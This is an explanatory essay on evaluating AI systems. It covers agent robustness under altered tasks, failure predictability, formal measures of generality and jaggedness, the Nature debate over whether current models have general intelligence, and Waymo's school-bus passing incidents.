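In October 2026, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the most capable models are also the most robust, in which case a buyer could skip these tests and choose on capability alone. The study covered ten models from seven companies. It used 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, in which agents carry out long jobs in ordinary software. The researchers altered one part of a task at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work, or the description of the tools. Each alteration removed something necessary, added something irrelevant, or introduced an error, which makes 12 combinations per task.

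All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. On average they lost 21.8% of their original score on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon. Four of them show how little the original score reveals:

| Model | APEX-Agents, original | APEX-Agents, altered | Share lost, APEX-Agents | Share lost, Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 12.6% |
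| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 24.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 28.1% |

Of the ten models tested on APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the original tasks and lost the largest share of it on the altered ones. It is only one point away from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose score hardly fell, on a general capability index. Kimi-K3 was the most robust model on APEX-Agents but still scored lower on the altered tasks than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a more robust model isn't always more useful.

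Across the ten models, capability and robustness had a weak positive link that was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that they are unrelated, because with ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so even a moderately strong link can go undetected. The three most capable models lost, on average, less than half as much performance as the others. The result does show that a general score can't replace testing a model in the job it will do.

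Some of the alterations require the agent to act differently. If a request omits a figure that the task depends on, the agent has to notice and ask for it, and if a manual is wrong, the agent has to doubt it. Xu and colleagues examined 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had solved the original task but failed the altered one, and found that it rarely questioned the information and often passed errors along unchecked. False tool descriptions harmed performance about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, probably because they cause no visible failure. The study has no human comparison, and a new employee might also trust a wrong manual.

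### Can anyone tell when a model will fail?

Mistakes do less harm when people can anticipate them, and an agent's own confidence may provide a warning. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after each task. They measured calibration, which is whether an agent that reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time, and discrimination, which is the chance that a random success has a higher rating than a random failure. An agent that reports 70% after every task and succeeds at 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for deciding which tasks to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

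The other possible warning is a person's sense of what is difficult. Lexin Zhou and colleagues studied this in *Nature* in 2024, with models up to GPT-4. To find out what people consider hard, they used questions on simple arithmetic, rearranged words, geography, science and the handling of information. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which reuses the data, reports 189 participants, aged 19 to 78, in the United States and Britain. Models did better on questions that people found easy, but even on the easiest ones, users could not rely on the larger models to make no mistakes. The larger models were also less likely than early ones to decline to answer, and they gave more wrong answers that sounded plausible, which people checking them often missed.

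Those models are now outdated, and the best current ones rarely fail at elementary text questions. The underlying problem has changed less than the reported figures. Humanity's First Exam selects failures for their shock value, so it consists of ones that a user's common sense would not predict.

People also judge a model by what they have already seen it do. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples of how people, after seeing a model get one question right or wrong, changed their expectations about another. These changes followed predictable patterns, but the models' successes didn't always match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its successes elsewhere led them to trust it too much.

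An agent that fails predictably can be more useful than one that fails less often. Suppose one agent mishandles 50 invoices out of 1,000 without flagging any of them, and another mishandles 100 but flags all of those and no others. To find the mistakes, a clerk has to check all 1,000 invoices from the first agent but only 100 from the second.

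## Measuring how general a system is

An AI system's failures are harder to predict because its skills don't go together the way people's usually do. Anyone who can solve research problems in mathematics can almost certainly count coffee mugs, so we rarely check. In an essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell discusses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that do excellently on some problems but fail surprisingly on similar ones. Jaggedness is this unevenness, and generality is both the breadth of tasks a system can do and how evenly it does them.

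An average score can hide jaggedness completely. These two invented systems have the same average on tests of four abilities:

| | Reading | Arithmetic | Spatial reasoning | Long-term memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even system | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Jagged system | 100% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The standard deviation of the four scores is zero for the even system and 42 points for the jagged one. Standard deviation measures unevenness but not generality, since a system that scored 0% on every test would also have a standard deviation of zero. A measure of generality has to account for both how high the scores are and how even they are. It also requires choosing the tasks and how to weight them, and much of the disagreement over generality comes from those choices.

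### Rival definitions of AGI

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in which tasks count. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

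Google DeepMind's 2023 definition grades systems by the share of people they outperform on a wide range of tasks. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers "a wide range" vague and prefers the explicit list of abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues drew up. ARC Prize's definition is based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

These definitions can give opposite verdicts on the same system. A program that could think as well as a graduate but couldn't move a box would be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave out physical skills. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, physical skills make up half the score:

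generality = 0.5 × average of four cognitive abilities + 0.5 × sensorimotor ability

A language model with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50%.

Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, notes that the term "AGI" once appeared only in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Public claims that AGI has arrived may not define it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no definition in two such claims made in September 2026.

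### Success in every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They include every environment that a computer could simulate. In each one, the agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. A very simple environment might reward the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. Chess is a more complex environment, with a reward for winning.

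The agent's score is a weighted sum over all of these environments:

universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment and is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 20-bit description counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description.

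The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10, but a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58. Testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

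By this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very low intelligence. It earns a high reward in chess, a complex environment with a tiny weight, and little reward anywhere else. Legg and Hutter point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Even a crude program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would outscore Deep Blue, because it could pick up simple patterns in many environments.

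The formula's main weakness is that nobody can calculate it, because there is no general way to find the shortest program, a problem it shares with Chollet's measure of learning efficiency. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore estimated it by testing simple agents on a sample of randomly generated programs. This makes the measure usable for small learning algorithms, but random programs have little in common with the tasks people want AI systems to do.

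The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for reasonable choices. But a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of language can make the scores entirely subjective. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to the preference for simplicity itself and doesn't accept Occam's razor as a justification for the formula.

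The two invented systems show how much the weights matter. Suppose that the tests of reading, arithmetic, spatial reasoning and memory were environments with descriptions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits. Real descriptions would be far longer, but the arithmetic works the same way:

even system: 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) = 0.56

jagged system: 1/2 + 1/4 + 0.4/8 + 0 = 0.80

The jagged system wins because it does best where the descriptions are shortest. If memory had the shortest description and reading the longest, the jagged system would score only 0.29 and lose. Under this formula, a specialist scores lower because of the reward it misses elsewhere, but unevenness itself does not lower the score.

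Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score especially well on a measure of generality designed to be free of human bias. Much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory information, and they suspected that some learning algorithms might do as well or better across all computable environments.

### One factor behind many scores

Psychologists approached the problem from test results. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and attributed this to a general factor, g. Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in scores such a factor can explain. After rescaling every test to have the same average and spread, it models each result as:

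score = loading × common factor + remainder

A test's loading measures how closely its scores follow the common factor. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in those scores that the factor explains, so a loading of 0.7 means the factor explains 49%. In people, a single factor typically explains 40% to 50% of the variation across a diverse set of tests.

A single factor can explain much more of the variation in test results among language models than among people. In 2023 David Ilić analysed the results of 1,232 models on a public leaderboard and 88 on another collection of language tests, and found that one factor explained 85% of the variation. Taken at face value, this would mean that one skill predicts another better in language models than in people, the opposite of what Mitchell describes.

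Both findings can be true, because factor analysis compares models with one another. Three invented models make the point:

| | Algebra | Counting mugs |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 10% |
| Medium model | 60% | 15% |
| Large model | 80% | 20% |

One factor explains all of the variation here, because a model that is better at algebra is always better at counting. Yet every model scores four times as high on algebra as on counting mugs, even though people find counting mugs far easier. Rescaling the tests removes this difference, so factor analysis can't detect a weakness that all models share. A test on which every system scores zero provides no information for the analysis.

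The 85% is also hard to compare with the human figure because the samples are very different. The leaderboard included models of widely varying sizes, many adapted from the same few originals, and tested them only on text. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one of them by Ilić and Gilles Gignac, that found a strong link between models' abilities and the amount of computing used to train them. A sample of people ranging from toddlers to adults would also show a very strong common factor, because older children do better at almost everything.

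The regularity is still useful because a new model that beats its rivals on several familiar benchmarks will probably beat them on similar ones, so a single number can summarise many results. On the Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, scores 162.5. The difference is good evidence of overall progress on the kinds of test the index includes, but it doesn't show whether the later model is less jagged.

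Factor analysis can't rank the even and jagged systems from their own scores alone, because the loadings have to come from a larger group. Suppose the loadings gave weights of 0.3 for reading, 0.4 for arithmetic, 0.2 for spatial reasoning and 0.1 for memory. Leaving aside the rescaling, the jagged system would get 78 and the even one 60. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the jagged system would get 42. Its unevenness would show up in the remainders, which are the differences between its scores and those the common factor predicts. Researchers who want to measure jaggedness with this method should therefore report the remainders as well as the factor score.

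### Matching abilities to demands

An overall ranking may be of little use to a manager choosing a system for a particular job. Lexin Zhou, who led the 2024 study of whether models fail where people expect them to, and colleagues proposed an alternative in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a task's demands on abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and recognising the limits of one's knowledge.

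A language model first uses the rubrics to rate each task. *Scales++* (2025), which reuses the method, describes ratings from 0 to 5 produced by GPT-4o. Researchers then test an AI system on many rated tasks. The system's ability profile consists of the level on each scale at which it succeeds about half the time. Finally, researchers train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a task's ratings whether the system will succeed.

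For a task with a single demand, the relation between ability and success might look like this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − demand)))

The number s controls how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. If s is 1.5, a system succeeds 50% of the time when the demand equals its ability, 82% of the time when the demand is one level lower, and 18% when it is one level higher. A jagged system has high ability on some scales and low ability on others.

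Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported that the method predicted success or failure with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That is less impressive if the model usually succeeds. If it solved 80% of the tasks, predicting success every time would be 80% accurate. The more important claim is that the assessor also predicts well on tasks and benchmarks it hasn't seen, because a test of generality has to be informative about new tasks.

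The method can only account for demands that the rubrics describe. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank cell in their grids of digits, GPT-4 did much worse but people did not. The rule behind the digits was as hard as before, so both versions would probably get similar ratings under the rubrics and the assessor would miss the drop. This seriously limits the method's use for studying jaggedness, which consists largely of failures one would not expect from a human description of the task.

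On a scale from 0 to 5, the even system might have level 3 in all four abilities, while the jagged one has levels 5, 5, 2 and 0. Neither is better at every task. The jagged system should do better at checking a set of accounts if that requires only level 4 in reading and arithmetic. But the even system is better for a job that requires level 2 in every ability, because the jagged one has level 0 in memory.

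### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through decades of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and used the rest to define ten for machines. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

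| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The points come from narrower skills. Long-term memory retrieval, for example, has 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently and 4 for not making things up. Both models scored 4 for fluency and 0 for not making things up. Both also scored zero on memory storage, where the tests include asking a model the next day how a story ended and checking whether it still follows a rule that a user gave it earlier.

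The table shows jaggedness that a single total doesn't. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but the gains were concentrated in some abilities, and storage, retrieval and speed didn't improve at all. Anyone can mark a system against the checklist by hand using the best tests available, which helps the checklist outlast any particular benchmark. However, two markers may reach different totals.

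The 57% score is for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the original scores. GPT-6 Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games suggests that on-the-spot reasoning has improved since GPT-5, but calculating a new total would require testing all ten abilities.

Adding the points lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another, so the even and jagged systems tie at 60%. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system scoring 90% on their own total could still have no long-term memory storage, which would limit it severely. They recommend publishing the whole profile. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, but a sum represents such an engine poorly.

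A geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, falls sharply when any score is very low. It gives the even system 60% and the jagged one 0%. But it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero, hiding all the progress between them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a compromise that combines several kinds of average, which penalise imbalance to different degrees.

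The list's categories were developed for people, and it is unclear how well they fit machines. If a person can recognise objects in photographs, we can assume a good deal about the rest of their eyesight. A model might recognise the objects but miscount them, so even the ten-part profile can hide uneven performance within a part. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the human theory specifies the abilities, but whoever adapts it must choose the weights, the conditions for testing memory and the way to combine scores.

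Many people would score below 100%. Calculus is worth 2 points, so a historian who never learned it could get at most 98%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents somebody highly proficient in everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. Their summary covers two models and no people, so it doesn't show how far a typical graduate would be from 100% or how uneven that graduate's scores would be.

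### Scores that depend on workarounds

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that a checklist tested on a single occasion can reward brittle workarounds. For example, a model may seem to remember a user's preferences because the software includes earlier conversations in its prompt. Without that text, the model can't recall them. Reynolds calls such a workaround a contortion when it substitutes for a missing ability, and compensation when it improves an ability the system already has.

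To tell them apart, Reynolds would test a system with all of its aids, with weakened aids and with none. These invented figures from the paper show the two patterns for a test of retrieving facts:

| | All aids | Weakened aids | No aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contortion | 80% | 45% | 20% |
| Compensation | 80% | 70% | 65% |

A checklist that tested only the first condition would give both systems the same score. Reynolds also proposes teaching a system new material and testing it again in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later. If it scored 80% at first and then 60%, 40% and 20%, it would have kept 75%, 50% and 25% of what it learned, for an average of 50%.

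The criticism applies only partly to the original checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about the same workarounds, which they call contortions, and they gave GPT-5 no points for memory storage despite its long context window. They also recommend rephrasing questions to detect whether a system was trained on the test. But they don't require every ability to be tested repeatedly over several days, so a high score on another ability could still come from an aid that later fails.

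Whether aids should count depends on the claim being made, as in the dispute over Apple's puzzles. But even for a claim about what the model itself has learned, removing its entire context may be more like giving a person amnesia than taking away their notebook.

Reynolds also objects to equal weights, arguing that a slow system can still learn over time, while one that stores nothing can't build on its experience. The alternative is to give more weight to abilities that are central to general intelligence in people, and Reynolds offers a sample set of weights, from 14% for reasoning down to 6% for speed. Applying them to the scores above raises GPT-5's total from 57% to 64%, because they count knowledge, reading and mathematics more heavily. They also reduce the weight of memory storage from 10% to 7%, so GPT-5 loses less for its poor memory storage, the weakness that motivated the objection.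 The weights are only illustrative, but the result shows that basing weights on human data doesn't necessarily correct the problem.

### How a small reweighting can break a claim of breadth

Every method so far depends on how much each task counts. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes this weighting part of the definition of AGI. A claim that a system is general must specify a set of tasks, how often each one comes up, how to measure success and what resources the system may use. One of the conditions for AGI is breadth, which means that the system must perform well enough on a task picked at random according to the stated frequencies with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure rate we are willing to tolerate.

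Majumdar then proves that a system with even one failing task can lose its breadth when the frequencies change. The proof is short:

1. Find a task on which the system fails.
2. Reduce the frequency of every task by the same proportion, η, which frees up a share η of the total.
3. Give that share to the failing task.
4. The system now fails at least a share η of the time. If η is larger than δ, it no longer meets the condition.

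A shift of η changes the total frequency of any set of tasks by at most η. If we tolerate few failures, a small shift is enough to exceed that tolerance. Suppose we tolerate failures on 5% of tasks and the system fails on 2%. After a shift of η, it fails on a fraction 0.02 + 0.98η of tasks, which exceeds 5% once η is above about 3.1%.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that *arbitrarily small* changes can invalidate AGI. The proof doesn't support this for a system whose failure rate is below the limit. In the example, a 1% shift can raise the failure rate to 3% at most, still within the limit. Only a system already at the limit could be pushed over it by an arbitrarily small shift. If the system failed on only 0.1% of tasks, the shift needed to exceed the limit would rise from 3.1% to 4.9%. As long as it fails at least one task, that shift can't rise above the 5% tolerance.

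Majumdar also argues that no program could decide from an agent's description whether the agent meets the full definition. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no algorithm can answer a non-trivial question about behaviour correctly for every program. But the theorem covers programs that may run for ever, while Majumdar's agents have limited resources. If there were finitely many tasks and each attempt had to stop by a deadline, a tester could in principle run them all and count the failures. In practice, nobody can list every task that "general" is supposed to cover.

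People would fail the reweighting test too. Almost nobody can multiply two ten-digit numbers mentally in a minute, so we could take any test on which people meet the 5% limit and give slightly more than 5% of the weight to such multiplications. Majumdar agrees, and says people don't satisfy any formal notion of generality either, since they are adapted to a particular range of tasks. The theorem therefore can't show that AI systems are less general than people.

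A comparison would have to establish how large a shift an AI system and humans can each withstand, and whether that shift is likely to happen. If a test of generality gave mental multiplication 5% of the weight, a low score on that part would matter little to an office where everyone has a calculator. But if the same weight went to counting objects in photographs, a low score there could rule out a model for a warehouse, even if it did everything else there better than the staff.

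## The argument from gaps to a failed capability claim

A warehouse manager who sees a model miscount boxes may conclude that it can't really count, whatever its maker claims. The reasoning behind that conclusion has four premises:

1. Having an ability means succeeding across the ordinary conditions in which people use it.
2. The system fails in some of those conditions.
3. The fault lies in the system and not in the test.
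4. People do not fail in a comparable way.

If all four hold, the system lacks an ability that people have, and a claim that it has the ability is false.

The word "across" can mean in every ordinary condition or in nearly every one. If it means every one, a single miscounted pallet proves that the model can't count, but the same standard would show that no human stock clerk can count either. If it means nearly every one, failing in *some* conditions isn't enough. The manager would have to show that the model fails often, or on a whole class of ordinary cases, such as boxes that partly hide each other. A sound version of the argument therefore needs failure rates, which can't be worked out from a screenshot of one absurd mistake.

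The comparison with people is meant to stop a critic from setting a standard that nobody meets. It may otherwise seem unnecessary, since a system that keeps failing lacks the ability no matter how well people do.

### The exchange in Nature

General intelligence is the broadest ability anyone claims for an AI system. In the Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have it. They start from the common informal definition that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They exclude requirements that people often add, such as perfection, mastery of every subject and a human-like design. They point out that no individual person is perfect or knows everything, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

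Their evidence comes in tiers, which they call a cascade. Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, lists three:

| Tier | Typical evidence | Do leading models meet it, in Chen and colleagues' view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
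| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not yet, and few people do |

Evidence for the lowest tier includes a March 2025 experiment in which judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Chen and colleagues don't treat any one result as decisive. They want machines held to the standard we use for other people, whose intelligence we judge from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

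Chen and colleagues also answer ten objections. Several concern things that models lack, such as a body or goals of their own. Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that an oracle that spoke only when asked a question could still be intelligent. Other objections are closer to the gaps that experiments measure. They answer the complaint that models need far more data than children by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They answer the complaint that models state falsehoods with confidence by arguing that people have false memories and do the same.

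In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of a reply published in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They argue that high scores are poor evidence of such competence because developers can train models on the tests or on close imitations. Systems can also pass some tests using tricks. Years ago, the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the Turing test by exploiting conversational cues and gullible judges.

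They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen, yet hardly anyone would credit them with flexible reasoning. In a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, their ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while models gave confident answers.

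### Does an ability have to hold up everywhere?

The premise that an ability has to hold across ordinary conditions rests on how we use capability claims. An employer told that an applicant can drive expects her to manage in the rain, at night and in an unfamiliar van. If she can only drive round her own block on dry afternoons, the claim has misled him, even though she does drive there. Quattrociocchi and colleagues apply the same standard to general intelligence, which is useful to know about mainly for what it would let us predict.

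The best objection is that abilities come in degrees. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the view that machines either have a cognitive ability at the human level or don't have it at all. On that view, any significant shortfall proves that the ability is absent. But people also differ in their abilities, and we don't conclude that a below-average reader can't read. A shortfall may show only that a model has less of an ability than people do.

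This objection weakens both sides. Chen and colleagues concede that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. If so, someone who sets it slightly higher and denies that models have reached it isn't making a factual mistake.

Kim Peek, the American who inspired the film *Rain Man*, illustrates the difficulty. He knew thousands of books by heart but relied on his father for everyday tasks such as dressing. That dependence counts against inferring from his memory that he could live alone, but not against the claim that he remembered the books. It is harder to say whether he had general intelligence, though most people would be reluctant to deny it. A critic who denies that a model has general intelligence because it fails at a few ordinary tasks should explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to Peek.

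One possible answer is that some of Peek's difficulties were physical, and Chen and colleagues themselves treat motor skills as separate from intelligence. A better answer is that the claim about Peek and a claim about a model have different uses. Companies may put thousands of copies of a model to work in offices because of a claim about its abilities, and the buyer often has only that claim to judge it by. Nobody proposed to use the claim about Peek's memory this way, and the people around him knew what he needed help with.

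Peek is an extreme case, but Musser notes that people with brain damage can also lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether people are truly general. Chen and colleagues knowingly assume that people are general. If that assumption is wrong, the gaps don't make models less general than people in any absolute sense, though a buyer can still compare models and people on each ability.

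### Are the failures ordinary, and do they still happen?

Many experiments support the premise that AI systems fail in ordinary conditions, such as when household objects are moved or irrelevant sentences are added to school arithmetic problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add a medical example from 2025, in which models kept giving correct answers when key information was missing but became unstable after minor changes. The correct answers are as worrying as the unstable ones, because a model that answers correctly without the key information must be relying on something else.

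But this evidence dates quickly, and testers often choose questions because models fail them. The reply in Nature described models as sensitive to the wording of a prompt, but by August 2026 this was much less true of leading models on school arithmetic. The reply also played down proofs of open mathematical problems. Some problems on the mathematician Paul Erdős's famous list had remained open because few people had tried them, and the models had mostly recombined known techniques. That description was reasonable at the time, but the Navier–Stokes problem is well known.

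Other weaknesses have lasted longer. In February 2026, a commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) blamed models' poor counting of objects in pictures on how developers had added vision to them, and expected the problem to disappear in one to three years. Nine months later, miscounting was still a common error on Humanity's First Exam, although the best models made few errors of any kind. This result gives some support to both the critic and the commenter.

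Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite economic evidence, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak support for the premise, because companies can be slow to adopt a capable system, and the estimate is a forecast that depends on assumptions about which tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each.

### A machine that never fails

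In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that would pass any conversational test of a fixed length, such as an hour. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into that time. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. Every reply is sensible, but Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own because it only looks things up.

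Nobody could build Block's table. Even if the judge had only 100 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, a conversation with 40 turns by the judge could go in 100^40, or 10^80, ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's point was about what "intelligent" means, so the size of the table doesn't affect it.

The four-premise argument doesn't apply to this machine, because it has no failures within its hour. Anyone who denies that it is intelligent must be relying on how it works. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, uses the same idea against Chen and colleagues. He argues that evidence about how somebody produces an answer is relevant, which is why we think less of a good answer if the person looked it up on a phone. He also says language models prove that an unintelligent system with mostly good outputs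 can be smaller than the universe. That assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

Tests can also distinguish a language model from Block's table. The table has no reply once a conversation goes past its last stored line, whereas models can solve school problems written after their training ended. The checks for memorised answers described earlier in effect test how much of a model's success comes from something like a table.

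Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, relies even more heavily on the process. Vannacci argues that we know how training statistically adjusts language models to predict the next token, and that this explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. On this view, establishing machine intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

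No machine that we understood could meet that condition, however capable it was. People could not meet it either if neuroscientists one day fully explained how a brain produces a proof, but it would be strange to conclude that mathematicians had never been intelligent. Knowing how a model was trained is also far from knowing what it learned. The small network that learned clock addition had the same training objective throughout, but it first relied on memorised sums and later on a general method.

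Quattrociocchi and colleagues go too far when they write that behavioural similarity gives no insight into the underlying process. If behaviour gave no such insight, the failures they list would not be evidence about the process either. Their examples do show that several different processes could produce success on one narrow test. Changing the conditions can rule some of them out, which is why a drop in a model's performance on changed tests is informative.

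### What driverless cars show about fault and comparison

Driving is a useful case for the other two premises because people do the same job on the same roads and regulators investigate the failures. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

Waymo's crash record looks much better than people's. AGI Society cites a peer-reviewed comparison by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (Traffic Injury Prevention, 2025). In 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury. Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, and serious crashes are rare enough to leave the 85% quite uncertain, but an advantage that large is unlikely to be an artifact of the method.

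The same cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights, which is illegal because children may be crossing. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 cases and Atlanta's schools nine by late January 2026. Waymo had updated its software by 17 November 2025 and then filed a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

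The update didn't end the problem. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the update. Waymo's recall filing lists no collisions.

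Waymo's cars may have improved somewhat after the software update, even though most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after it. The new school year had begun only about three months before the update, and about eight more months of school followed before the inquiry opened. If the count covers that whole period and the cars had kept passing buses at a constant rate, roughly three quarters of the incidents would have come after the update. A bare majority could therefore reflect some improvement, particularly if Waymo was driving more miles by then. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the total is hidden, Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and the inquiry is not a finding.

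It can be hard to say where a fault lies. In a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, examined by the NTSB (the federal agency that investigates transport accidents), a remote agent in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt, and the Waymo car then drove past a school bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) blames the agent. That is fair if the capability claim concerns the software's own decisions, although software that could judge school buses reliably wouldn't have needed the agent's answer. If Waymo claims that its *service* is safe around school buses, the error counts fully against that claim, because the agent is part of the service.

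### How often people fail, and how

People pass school buses too. Six vehicles passed the bus in that incident, including a passenger vehicle following the Waymo. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, says human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year before the district reduced them. He is confident that Waymo does better than people.

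His figures don't establish it. Two dozen violations in the first five months of a school year would, at that pace, make about 45 over the full year, or one for every 220 by human drivers. So Waymo had the lower rate only if more than one Waymo met a stopped bus in Austin for every 220 human-driven vehicles that did. Peña's statement doesn't give that ratio. The district has since reduced the human figure, so Waymo would now need an even larger share of the traffic to have the lower rate.

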